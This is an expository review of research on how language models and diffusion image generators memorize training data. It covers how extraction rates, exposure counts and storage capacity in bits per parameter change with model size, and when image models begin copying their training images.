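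Most of what models reproduce without a training prefix is also duplicated text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, against their full training data. In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, with no prompt or one common word as they did with a training prefix. Most of it was licences, code and templates. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% for training prefixes.

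Since extraction mostly finds duplicated text, a rising extraction rate is weak evidence that larger models store more rare text. Counterfactual scores are a better test because they are highest for text with nothing similar elsewhere in the training data. But Zhang and colleagues measured them at only one model size, so their scores can't show whether memorization of such text grows with scale.

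## Why larger models memorize after fewer exposures

A larger model's capacity to store more text doesn't alone explain why it memorizes a passage after fewer exposures. Each batch of examples changes the model's parameters slightly, and extra capacity does not by itself make each update store more. The speed of memorization matters most for rare text, because the model has only two opportunities to memorize a passage that appears twice in the training data.

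Measured in bits, the number of exposures a model needs is roughly

exposures ≈ bits to learn / (bits gained per exposure - bits lost before the next one)

A larger model may already predict much of a passage, which leaves fewer bits to learn. It may also learn more from each exposure or forget less between exposures. Most experiments on ordinary text can't distinguish these explanations.

### Passes over the training data

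In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) followed models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters through training. They count a token as memorized if the model ranks it first, given the text before it. They define "exact memorization" as the share of training tokens that are memorized. T(N, τ) is the number of times a model with N parameters must see each training example before that share reaches τ.

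On a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, larger models needed steadily fewer passes to reach 90% memorization. Size made almost no difference at a threshold of 40%, which every model reached within the first few passes.

Exact memorization is accuracy on the training data, so it includes tokens that the model could have predicted without having seen the text. This is a serious problem at low thresholds but matters less at 90%, which is far above the accuracy language models achieve on unseen prose.

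Tirumala and colleagues also checked two simpler explanations, learning rate and overfitting. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, differed between their models, but the larger models still reached 90% sooner when all sizes used the same rate. Larger models also memorized more of the data before they began to overfit, meaning before their performance on held-out text began to worsen.

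The one exception was among models trained to fill in hidden words on the Wikipedia data. Smaller models memorized faster at first, and larger ones were faster only for memorization thresholds above 60–70%.

### Counting exposures

Researchers can control for predictable text by randomly choosing which texts a model sees. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data between 0 and 256 times each. The texts inserted zero times show how well a model does without exposure. Trained on the same 500 billion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters memorized more from the same number of copies than a model with 1 billion, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies.

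The number of exposures needed also depends on how memorization is measured. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but verbatim reproduction increased only at 16 copies.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained three models on 83 billion tokens that included book excerpts of 8,192 tokens, repeated up to 128 times. Substantial verbatim recall took about 64 exposures at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 3 billion and 16 at 8 billion. The next table shows the longest continuation, in tokens, that each model reproduced perfectly from the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The number of excerpts, out of 500, is in brackets.

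| Parameters | 8 exposures | 16 exposures | 32 exposures | 64 exposures | 128 exposures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | none | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3 billion | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three exposures. Extending their three thresholds along a power law gives about four exposures, but those thresholds are approximate because the researchers tested only powers of two as exposure counts. The advantage of size also depended on where the prompt began. When the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens into an excerpt, the 3-billion-parameter model recalled slightly more than the 8-billion one.

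In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models. They further trained seven existing Llama-type models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles in groups of 200. During this training, each model saw one group once, another four times and another six times, and never saw a control group. An article counted as memorized if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly.

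After six passes, the models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the articles on average. The two 70-billion-parameter models had memorized about 5% after one pass, and 47% (Llama 2) and 67% (Llama 3.1) after six.

The 405-billion-parameter model could already complete more than 10% of the control articles before the experiment began, but it then memorized new ones more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models. Singh and colleagues think it was slower because they used the same training settings for every size, and very large models probably need different ones. They also ran the largest model only once. Its result is weak evidence that the trend reverses, but it shows that a larger model doesn't memorize faster under all conditions.

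The jump between 13 and 70 billion parameters is probably less abrupt than it looks, because the test requires an exact match on all 50 tokens. The Llama 3.1 models' original training data also included Wikipedia, so the single pass was not a true first exposure. The 70-billion-parameter models may have already partly memorized some of the text they appeared to learn in one pass.

### What models lose between exposures

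Tirumala and colleagues measured forgetting by interrupting training, showing the model a held-out set of text once, and then resuming with the usual data. The share of held-out tokens that the model predicted correctly dropped quickly and then levelled off. The level at which it settled, which they call the forgetting baseline, was higher in larger models, and they conclude that larger models forget less.

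The floor is weaker evidence than it seems because it also reflects how accurately a model predicts text in general. Larger models predict unseen text better, so the floor would rise with size even if every model forgot everything specific to the held-out set. In the 125-million-parameter model, showing the set several times raised the floor by only about a percentage point, which suggests that most of the floor came from general predictive ability.

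Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by subtracting what the model could predict beforehand. They wrote passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them while continuing to train OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. After each exposure, they measured the peak rise in the log probability of a phrase from the passage over the next 50 updates. The rise was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model, which is fairly direct evidence that larger language models gain more from each exposure.

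The gain then shrank, following a power law in the number of training steps. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason models learn rare facts poorly, since the gain from one exposure can fade before the next.

By contrast, Eichin and colleagues studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that larger models forget less, but did not find that they memorize faster. In larger models, updates from other training data and weight decay (a routine step that shrinks parameters toward zero) did less to undo stored passages. In the largest models, weight decay slightly helped preserve those passages on average.

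Their result on speed may depend on which passages they tested. For each model, they sampled passages that it had memorized by the end of training. The larger models' samples may therefore have included harder passages, which could hide a difference in speed.

Because models forget, the timing of exposures also matters. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. They ran this experiment only on 1-billion-parameter models, so it is unclear how much more a larger model would have kept.

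### Memorizing random bits

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ruled out the possibility that larger models have less to learn. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits. Such data has no patterns, so a model can predict the next bit better than chance only by storing the sequences.

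The sequences appeared in training with Zipf frequencies. Over the full training run of the 12-layer models, the most common sequence would appear about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. The researchers also trained simpler one-layer models and varied the size of both types.

A sequence counted as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Even a model that has stored every sequence cannot reliably predict every bit, because it takes about 17 bits to tell 100,000 sequences apart, and its predictions are guesses until the earlier bits identify the sequence.

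Larger models memorized more sequences, and they generally memorized a sequence of a given rank earlier. Within each model, rarer sequences also needed fewer presentations than common ones. The number of presentations needed at rank k followed

n_k ≈ A × k^-α

where A is a constant for each model. The exponent α was about 0.7 for the 12-layer models and 0.85 for the one-layer models, whatever their size. A sequence that was ten times rarer therefore needed about a fifth as many presentations in the 12-layer models and a seventh as many in the one-layer models.

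Random sequences are all equally hard to memorize, so a sequence can't be easier to memorize just because it is rare. But models usually memorize rare sequences later in training. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that memorizing some sequences makes a model better at memorizing others, an effect they call meta-memorization.

### How fast the rate grows

The exponent α also gives an estimate of how quickly memorization speeds up. Suppose that at training step t, a model stores r(t) bits of whatever sequence it sees, and let R(t) be the sum of r over all steps so far. If the sequence at rank k appears with probability p_k, the model has stored about p_k × R(t) bits of it by step t. It finishes memorizing the sequence at step τ_k, when this total reaches the sequence's length of N bits:

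p_k × R(τ_k) ≈ N

The derivation then takes three steps.

1. If p_k is proportional to k^-ρ, then R(τ_k) must be proportional to k^ρ.
2. The number of presentations n_k is about p_k × τ_k. Since n_k is proportional to k^-α, τ_k must be proportional to k^(ρ - α).
3. If the rate r(t) grows as t^β, its sum R(t) grows as t^(β + 1). Substituting τ_k makes R(τ_k) proportional to k^((ρ - α)(β + 1)).

The exponents from steps 1 and 3 must match, so (ρ - α)(β + 1) = ρ, which gives

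β = α / (ρ - α)

If every sequence needed the same number of presentations, α and β would both be zero and the rate would be constant. Zipf sampling has ρ = 1, so the measured values give a β of about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. Doubling the training time would then multiply the rate by about 5 for the 12-layer models and about 50 for the one-layer models.

These figures are imprecise because β changes rapidly as α approaches 1. An α of 0.9 would make β 9, and at α = 1 all sequences would cross the threshold at the same step. The one-layer model's α is close enough to 1 that a slow start followed by very fast learning might describe the result nearly as well as a power law.

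The derivation also ignores forgetting. Forgetting probably doesn't cause the effect, because a model has more time to forget a rare sequence between presentations, which should raise the number of presentations it needs to memorize the sequence.

Because α hardly varies with size, β doesn't explain why larger models memorize faster. In every model, the number of presentations stops falling beyond some rank. Larger models are faster because they reach a higher rank before this happens, so their memorization speeds up for longer and reaches a higher rate.

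### Switching to new sequences

To test meta-memorization directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. This was true of both common and rare sequences.

This experiment separates memorization speed from capacity better than any comparison between model sizes. The model had the same number of parameters before and after the switch, and if anything less spare capacity afterwards, because it still stored the old sequences. But it memorized the new sequences faster.

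The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. Most took more than one.

### Where the speed comes from

In each transformer layer, attention heads collect information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network (MLP) then processes it at each position. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the MLPs store memorized sequences while the attention heads learn a reusable way of identifying them.

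They tested this with the one-layer models from the switching experiment, which had forgotten the original sequences by the end of training. They replaced the final model's MLP with the one from just before the switch and kept the newer attention heads. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. The old MLP must therefore have held information about them, and the newer attention heads could still retrieve some of it.

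In another test, the researchers showed the models 1,000 new sequences and trained a simple classifier to identify each one from the model's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy was above 80% from early in training when it used the attention heads' output, but stayed well below 50% when it used the MLP's output. When the researchers froze the attention heads and trained only the MLP on new sequences, models whose attention output made sequences easier to identify also memorized more accurately.

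This may explain the effect of size, because larger models have more heads or wider ones, which can pass more information about a sequence to the MLP. Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model with this bottleneck, and it also recovered faster after a switch when it had more heads. But they designed it around their explanation, so the result shows that the explanation could work, not that it accounts for the whole effect in real transformers.

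An experiment by Tirumala and colleagues fits this idea. When they put a unique document number in front of every training example, a 125-million-parameter model memorized the text faster. Part of the gain came from adding the document numbers to the vocabulary, which also added parameters, but using them as labels helped further. The researchers also found that models memorize nouns and numbers before other words, perhaps because these help to identify a passage.

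### From random bits to text

The random-bit experiments show that larger models can memorize faster even when the data has no patterns to help them predict it. Better knowledge of language therefore can't be the only reason they memorize faster, but it may still contribute when they memorize text. For example, if a small model initially gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1/8, it has 150 bits to learn, while a larger model that starts at 1/4 has 100.

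Nguyen and colleagues also used only one learning rate, and left out the very largest models because those models failed to converge with it. They note that language models have to learn reusable patterns while they memorize, which could strengthen or weaken meta-memorization.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models get faster at memorizing during training. *Retentive or Forgetful?*, a 2023 study of older models such as BERT and GPT-2, found that models memorized new facts faster after longer training. But Chang and colleagues compared OLMo models after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and found that the models did not gain significantly more from each exposure as training went on. The result was the same with a constant learning rate. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through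 training, although they have more unused capacity before that.

These findings would be compatible if language models speed up early in training and then level off, as the random-bit models do beyond a certain rank. OLMo may have leveled off before 170 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter model learned much less stably at its earliest checkpoint than it did later, and less stably than the 7-billion-parameter model at the same stage. They suggest that models need some training before they can acquire facts reliably, and that smaller models may need more of it.

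## How many bits a model can store per parameter

Researchers can also use the random sequences that Nguyen and colleagues used to study speed to measure capacity, the largest number of bits about its training data that a model can be made to store. The most widely cited estimate, from *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, final version 2026), is that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other researchers' estimates range from half a bit to nearly four.

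### Separating stored examples from general knowledge

A trained model shortens the code for its training data in two ways. It has learned patterns that hold for all data of that kind, and it has stored details of particular examples. Morris and colleagues first measure the two together:

total information = H(data) - H(data given the model)

Here H is the length in bits of the shortest possible description. They then ask how many bits the model would save someone who already had a perfect account of the process that generates the data:

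unintended memorization = H(data given the process) - H(data given the process and the model)

Generalization is whatever remains of the total.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a text, so they use code lengths based on model probabilities instead. A second model, called the reference, stands in for the process that generates the data. If the reference gives a passage probability q, encoding it takes -log2 q bits. If the trained model gives it probability p, someone with both models can use whichever code is shorter. The saving is

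unintended memorization of a passage ≈ max(0, log2 p - log2 q)

Suppose a passage takes 150 bits to encode with the reference model and 60 with the trained model. The trained model's unintended memorization of the passage is then about 90 bits. If the passage took 170 bits to encode with the trained model, the estimate would be zero.

For ordinary text, the reference is a larger model trained on much more data, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that model predicts text. If the reference is poor at predicting legal prose, for instance, the general skill of the model being measured will look like memorization.

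### The plateau on random tokens

With random tokens, no reference model is necessary. If each token is an independent, equally likely choice from a vocabulary of V tokens, then N sequences of S tokens contain N × S × log2 V bits, and no general knowledge can shorten their code. Any saving must come from storage:

stored bits = N × S × log2 V - code length under the trained model

Morris and colleagues trained small models from scratch on larger and larger sets of such sequences. A model stores nearly all of a small set, so at first the number of stored bits grows in line with the data. It then levels off at the model's capacity, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

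*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used the same method with 64-token sequences and a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 million parameters could store about 5,100 of these sequences. If it trained on 20,000 sequences, it could still store only 3.6 million bits, an average of 180 bits per sequence.

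Models trained in 16-bit precision could store an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and models trained in 32-bit precision could store 3.83. Doubling the memory for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra 16 bits don't store training data that the model can use.

Tan and colleagues got a similar result when they trained all the parameters of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random sequences. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, even though it had first been trained on Wikipedia text. All these figures are amounts that models stored under particular training procedures, so a model might store more under a better procedure.

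### What happens with ordinary text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated short passages of web text. On the same data, larger models had more unintended memorization. For a given model size, unintended memorization grew with the dataset until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as they added more data.

The change coincided with a peak in test loss. Morris and colleagues found this peak where the information in the dataset roughly matched the model's capacity. Such a peak is part of a known pattern called double descent, in which performance on new data improves as models grow, worsens around the size where a model can just fit its training data, and then improves again.

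Their explanation is that the model can store each example separately until there is more data than it can store. It then has to share information between examples, and patterns that apply to many examples usually apply to new ones too. The position of the peak fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

As the dataset grew, the rate at which models exactly reproduced training text also fell to the rate for unseen text. The researchers had removed duplicates, so this result doesn't apply to the heavily duplicated text that makes up most extracted passages.

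A model trained on far more data than it could store still memorized some texts strongly, and these tended to contain rare words. The researchers scored each text with TF-IDF, a standard measure that is high when a text contains words that are rare in other texts. Among texts with some unintended memorization, those with higher scores had more of it. Of the 20 most memorized sequences, 17 included Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, though the dataset was mainly English. Given only the first token of one Japanese sequence, the model reproduced the rest, even though the sequence was one of about 260,000 in the training data.

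This is better evidence than extraction counts that models store rare material, because duplicates can't explain it. But part of the pattern follows from how memorization is measured. A passage's unintended memorization can't exceed the number of bits needed to encode it with the reference model, so unusual text can score higher, especially if the reference model is weak in the text's language. The analysis also covered only one small model, so it doesn't show whether larger models store more rare text.

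Morris and colleagues also fitted a curve that predicts the success of membership inference from the ratio of data to capacity. Success falls toward chance as that ratio rises. For language models trained on today's amounts of data, the curve predicts that a simple test based on loss will fail on the average training text, though it could still succeed on unusual texts.

### When memorizing is faster than generalizing

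An early version of the paper used "grokking" for the change that begins when capacity is full. The term usually refers to the long delay between a model fitting its training examples and doing well on new ones. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, show that capacity alone doesn't determine when this delay appears.

Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number p, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after p. A model can either store the answers or learn the rule. For p = 113, they trained on half of the possible problems. Storing those answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. They measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for their models, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize the answers.

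Two training times were measured for each model size. The generalization time is the number of passes over the data needed to answer 99% of unseen problems correctly. The memorization time is the number of passes needed to fit 99% of a set of random labels containing as many bits as the real answers.

The smallest models learned neither the training answers nor the rule. Somewhat larger models had enough capacity to memorize the answers, but they learned the rule without delay because that was faster than memorizing. As models grew further, the time needed to memorize the answers fell more steeply than the time needed to learn the rule. Once memorizing became faster, models memorized the answers first and learned the rule later.

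Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the delay began, but the delay typically began in models about 32% smaller than the crossing predicted. Storing some answers may also affect how quickly a model learns the rule, and the generalization time doesn't separate the two processes.

Memorization time depended mainly on f, the size of the dataset in bits divided by the model's capacity:

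passes needed ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

A dataset that would fill a tenth of the model's capacity takes about 37 passes to memorize, and one that would fill half takes about 3,100. The same data fills a smaller share of a larger model's capacity, so the formula reproduces the finding that larger models memorize faster. The formula is a curve fitted to measurements and doesn't identify the mechanism.

Song and Ye also fitted curves to their results for primes up to 139 and used them to predict results for larger primes, which give larger datasets. According to the curves, no model size would show a consistent delay beyond p ≈ 168. They found five exceptions at primes between 173 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199 among the sizes they tried. So with enough data, a model may learn a simple rule first even if it has room to memorize. The experiments don't show whether this applies to natural language,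 where there is no single rule to learn.

### Why the estimates differ

Song and Ye's capacity estimate is less than a quarter of 3.6 bits per parameter, and several other estimates fall between these two figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models learn from artificial biographies. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained very small models on random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

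| Study | Training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Any reduction in code length | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random tokens | Any reduction in a sequence's code length | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random tokens | The same | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Artificial biographies | Facts about each person | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
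| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Datasets recalled without error | 2.04 to 2.19 for larger datasets |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Reduction in the labels' code length | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits | Sequences recalled with 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on estimates from Allen-Zhu and Li and from Morris and colleagues. The lower figures in the table come from quite different conditions, so they don't show that this range is wrong.

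One difference is what the researchers count. Each biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, and a choice of two pronouns. Together these amount to about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name. The place of work adds no bits because the employer determines it.

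Only the facts in the biographies count, although the model also has to learn how the sentences express them. With random tokens, every bit the model saves counts. The figure for facts should therefore be lower, but it measures something more useful, because a model that has learned the facts can answer a question about a person's birth date, which it could not do if it had only stored a string of text.

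Estimates also depend on the threshold for counting an item as stored. Nguyen and colleagues credit a model with all 100 bits of a sequence once it predicts 90% of them, which overstates what it has stored. But they give no credit for sequences below the threshold, however much of them the model has learned. Basareh and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a model fails on the whole dataset if it gets a single answer wrong.

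Song and Ye give partial credit but subtract bits when a model is confidently wrong. They also trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and these settings make memorization harder. Their capacity figure is useful for comparing their own models but is probably a poor guide to the capacity of language models in general.

Training time has a large effect on the measured bits per parameter. Tan and colleagues' whole-model figure was 3.04 after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when it was still rising slowly. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps. Nguyen and colleagues trained for at most 200,000, and the loss was still falling when they stopped.

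*Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a search system whose language model learns to answer queries with web addresses, shows how far a large model can be from its limit after a few exposures. A model with 600 million parameters stored 0.19 bits per parameter after two exposures per query. After 16 exposures, it stored 0.69 bits per parameter and ranked the correct address first for 67.4% of its training queries. A 14-billion-parameter model did so for 64.3% after two exposures.

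More training eventually stops increasing how much a model memorizes. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), models with 44 and 69 million parameters could not reach 95% memorization of a set of facts that exceeded their capacity, even after 3,000 passes.

For rare material, the figures for short training are more relevant than the maximum. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that models store facts seen only 100 times at the lower rate of 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were uninformative, models stored about a twentieth as much about useful facts seen 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. How much a model can store about rare facts therefore depends on its other training data as well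 as its size.

### Which parameters to count

Basareh and colleagues say their results challenge the idea that capacity grows in proportion to parameters. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of facts, tuning the training settings extensively and showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to limited tuning and training time.

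Counting all the parameters largely removes the challenge. Each entity in their data has its own token, and the model's embedding table holds a list of trainable numbers for every token. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that memorized it had 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. That works out to about 150 bits per parameter, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. The embedding table had roughly another 316,000 parameters, and including them brings the result down to about 2.2 bits per parameter.

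The researchers report this calculation, which gives 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets. They also spread 9,216 facts over fewer entities and more relations, which made the embedding table smaller. The width needed then rose from 6 to about 45, so the rest of the model had to grow as the table shrank. These results support a capacity of around 2 bits per parameter for facts, even with very long training.

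Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can memorize N labels with a number of parameters that grows only as the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors. A million labels would require on the order of 1,000 parameters. But a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would need about 1,000 bits of precision. The proof therefore doesn't imply that a model with 16-bit parameters could do the same.

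With the same number of trainable parameters, capacity depends on where those parameters are in the network. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapters on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for adapters on the attention layers. The scale of the network's outputs could matter even more. An adapter on a frozen network with random parameters stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's outputs were too small to express a confident prediction. When the researchers added one trainable number to scale those outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

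Mixture-of-experts models store nearly as much per parameter as ordinary ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3 in models with 32 experts, even though these models used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Capacity therefore depends mainly on the total number of parameters. They also found that rounding parameters to 8 bits after training lost none of the stored facts, while rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

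### From an average to whole passages

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to reproduce the text.

But a model doesn't have to spread its capacity evenly. Suppose a reference model encodes ordinary prose at 2.5 bits per token. Storing a 100-token passage completely then takes 250 bits, so the 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 115 million such passages. They would make up less than 0.1% of the training data but contain as much text as 115,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each.

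This estimate is high because it applies a figure from small models trained for a long time on random data to a large model trained on most of its text only a few times. It also assumes that no capacity is used for general knowledge. At 1 bit per parameter, the average would be about 0.0005 bits per token, and the model could still store 32 million passages.

When capacity is limited, storing repeated text reduces a model's loss more than storing text that occurs once. A passage takes about 250 bits to store whether it occurs once or 1,000 times, but storing it reduces the total loss by about 250 bits for each copy. With 1,000 copies, the reduction is about 250,000 bits over one pass through the data.

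Tan and colleagues measured how unevenly a model can store its training data. They trained adapters with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, showing them each problem three times. The adapters stored about 193 bits specific to those problems, or a tenth of a bit per problem. For another task, they hid random eight-digit numbers of 26.4 bits each among the training examples. Adapters of the same size stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

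Very large models also memorize unevenly. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store only about 0.1 bits per token of a 15-trillion-token training set. Yet it could complete more than 10% of the Wikipedia articles that Singh and colleagues used as controls. The 70-billion-parameter model from the same family had no comparable recall.

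## When image generators copy their training images

The most widely used image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures instead of predicting tokens. They can also reproduce training data, and larger ones begin to do so earlier in training. Researchers have mostly studied how long a diffusion model trains before it starts copying, rather than how many bits it can store per parameter.

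### Why a perfect fit produces only copies

During training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to each image, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one, so the estimate with the lowest average error is a weighted average of all of them. If the only possibilities are the n training images x1 to xn, the best estimate for a noisy image y is

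estimate = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wn × xn

where each weight wi is proportional to e^(-(distance from y to xi)² / 2σ²) and σ is the noise level. Suppose y is at distance 2 from one training image and 4 from another. At σ = 4, the nearer image gets about 1.5 times the weight of the other, and at σ = 1 it gets about 400 times the weight. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to a single training image, and the process ends there.

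A network that fitted its training set perfectly would produce only training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, mention one exception, a dataset whose size grows exponentially with the number of values in each image, but no real dataset is that large. Diffusion models create new images only because training stops short of a perfect fit.

### The first copies

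Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, searched for generated pictures containing an object that also appears, essentially unchanged, in a training image, using the best of ten image-matching methods they tested. Models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces from the CelebA collection produced copies, while a model trained on the whole collection produced faces that were very similar to training images but not the same. The researchers found no copying in a model trained on ImageNet. They did find it in Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model with far more training data, although they searched only 12 million of its training images.

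Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for near-exact copies of whole images. They took the captions of Stable Diffusion's 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so they flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. Many pictures matched only because they shared a plain background, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared pictures by their least similar pair of corresponding tiles. Among the 175 million generated pictures, they found copies of 94 training images that fell within a fixed limit on pixel differences, and checking candidates by eye raised the total to 109.

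Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The search concentrated on duplicated images, so it gives little evidence of how often the model copies others. About a million pictures generated by smaller models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, included copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection. After the researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the count was 986. The comparison is rough because the higher count combined results from 16 models, each trained on half the data, but removing duplicates did not end the copying.

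*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training image but varies some of it. Webster found them even in newer systems whose developers had removed duplicate training images.

These early studies could not isolate the effect of model size. Nasr and colleagues also tested Google's Imagen, which has 2 billion parameters to Stable Diffusion's 890 million. Imagen copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images, a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the top 1,000 images are a more extreme selection than the top 350,000. The researchers also tested the images that were farthest from their neighbors in the training data. Imagen copied 3 of its 500, while Stable Diffusion copied none of its 10,000. The researchers attribute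 the difference partly to Imagen's greater capacity, but Imagen had also trained for more steps and on a smaller dataset, either of which could produce the same result.

### Two training times

Bonnaire and colleagues separated these factors by training small models on grayscale CelebA faces and varying one factor at a time. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Several later studies use the same test, which can miss copies of an image that appears more than once in the training set, because the two nearest training images are then about equally close.

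In a model with 4 million parameters trained on images of faces, good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so doubling the dataset doubled the time before copying. Each step used up to 512 images, so the model had trained on each image about 150,000 times before copying began. Adam, the optimizer most developers use, needs far fewer steps.

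Larger models reached both points sooner. Across widths W of 16, 32 and 64 (the number of channels in the network's first layers), the results for n training images roughly follow

steps until good samples ≈ 3,000,000 / W

steps until copying ≈ 9,600 × n / W

The 9,600 comes from the figure of 300 steps per image at width 32. The table shows the times these formulas give.

| Width | Parameters | Steps until good samples | Steps until copying, 1,024 images | Steps until copying, 4,096 images |
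| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 | 610,000 | 2.5 million |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 310,000 | 1.2 million |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 150,000 | 610,000 |

After a million steps on 4,096 faces, only the largest of these three models would be copying. But it also learned to make good faces sooner, and the ratio between the time a model takes to start copying and the time it takes to make good faces is the same for all three. Comparing models at an equal number of steps therefore exaggerates how prone larger models are to copying, because they are further along in training. The tested sizes span only a factor of 16, so the formulas may not hold for models with billions of parameters.

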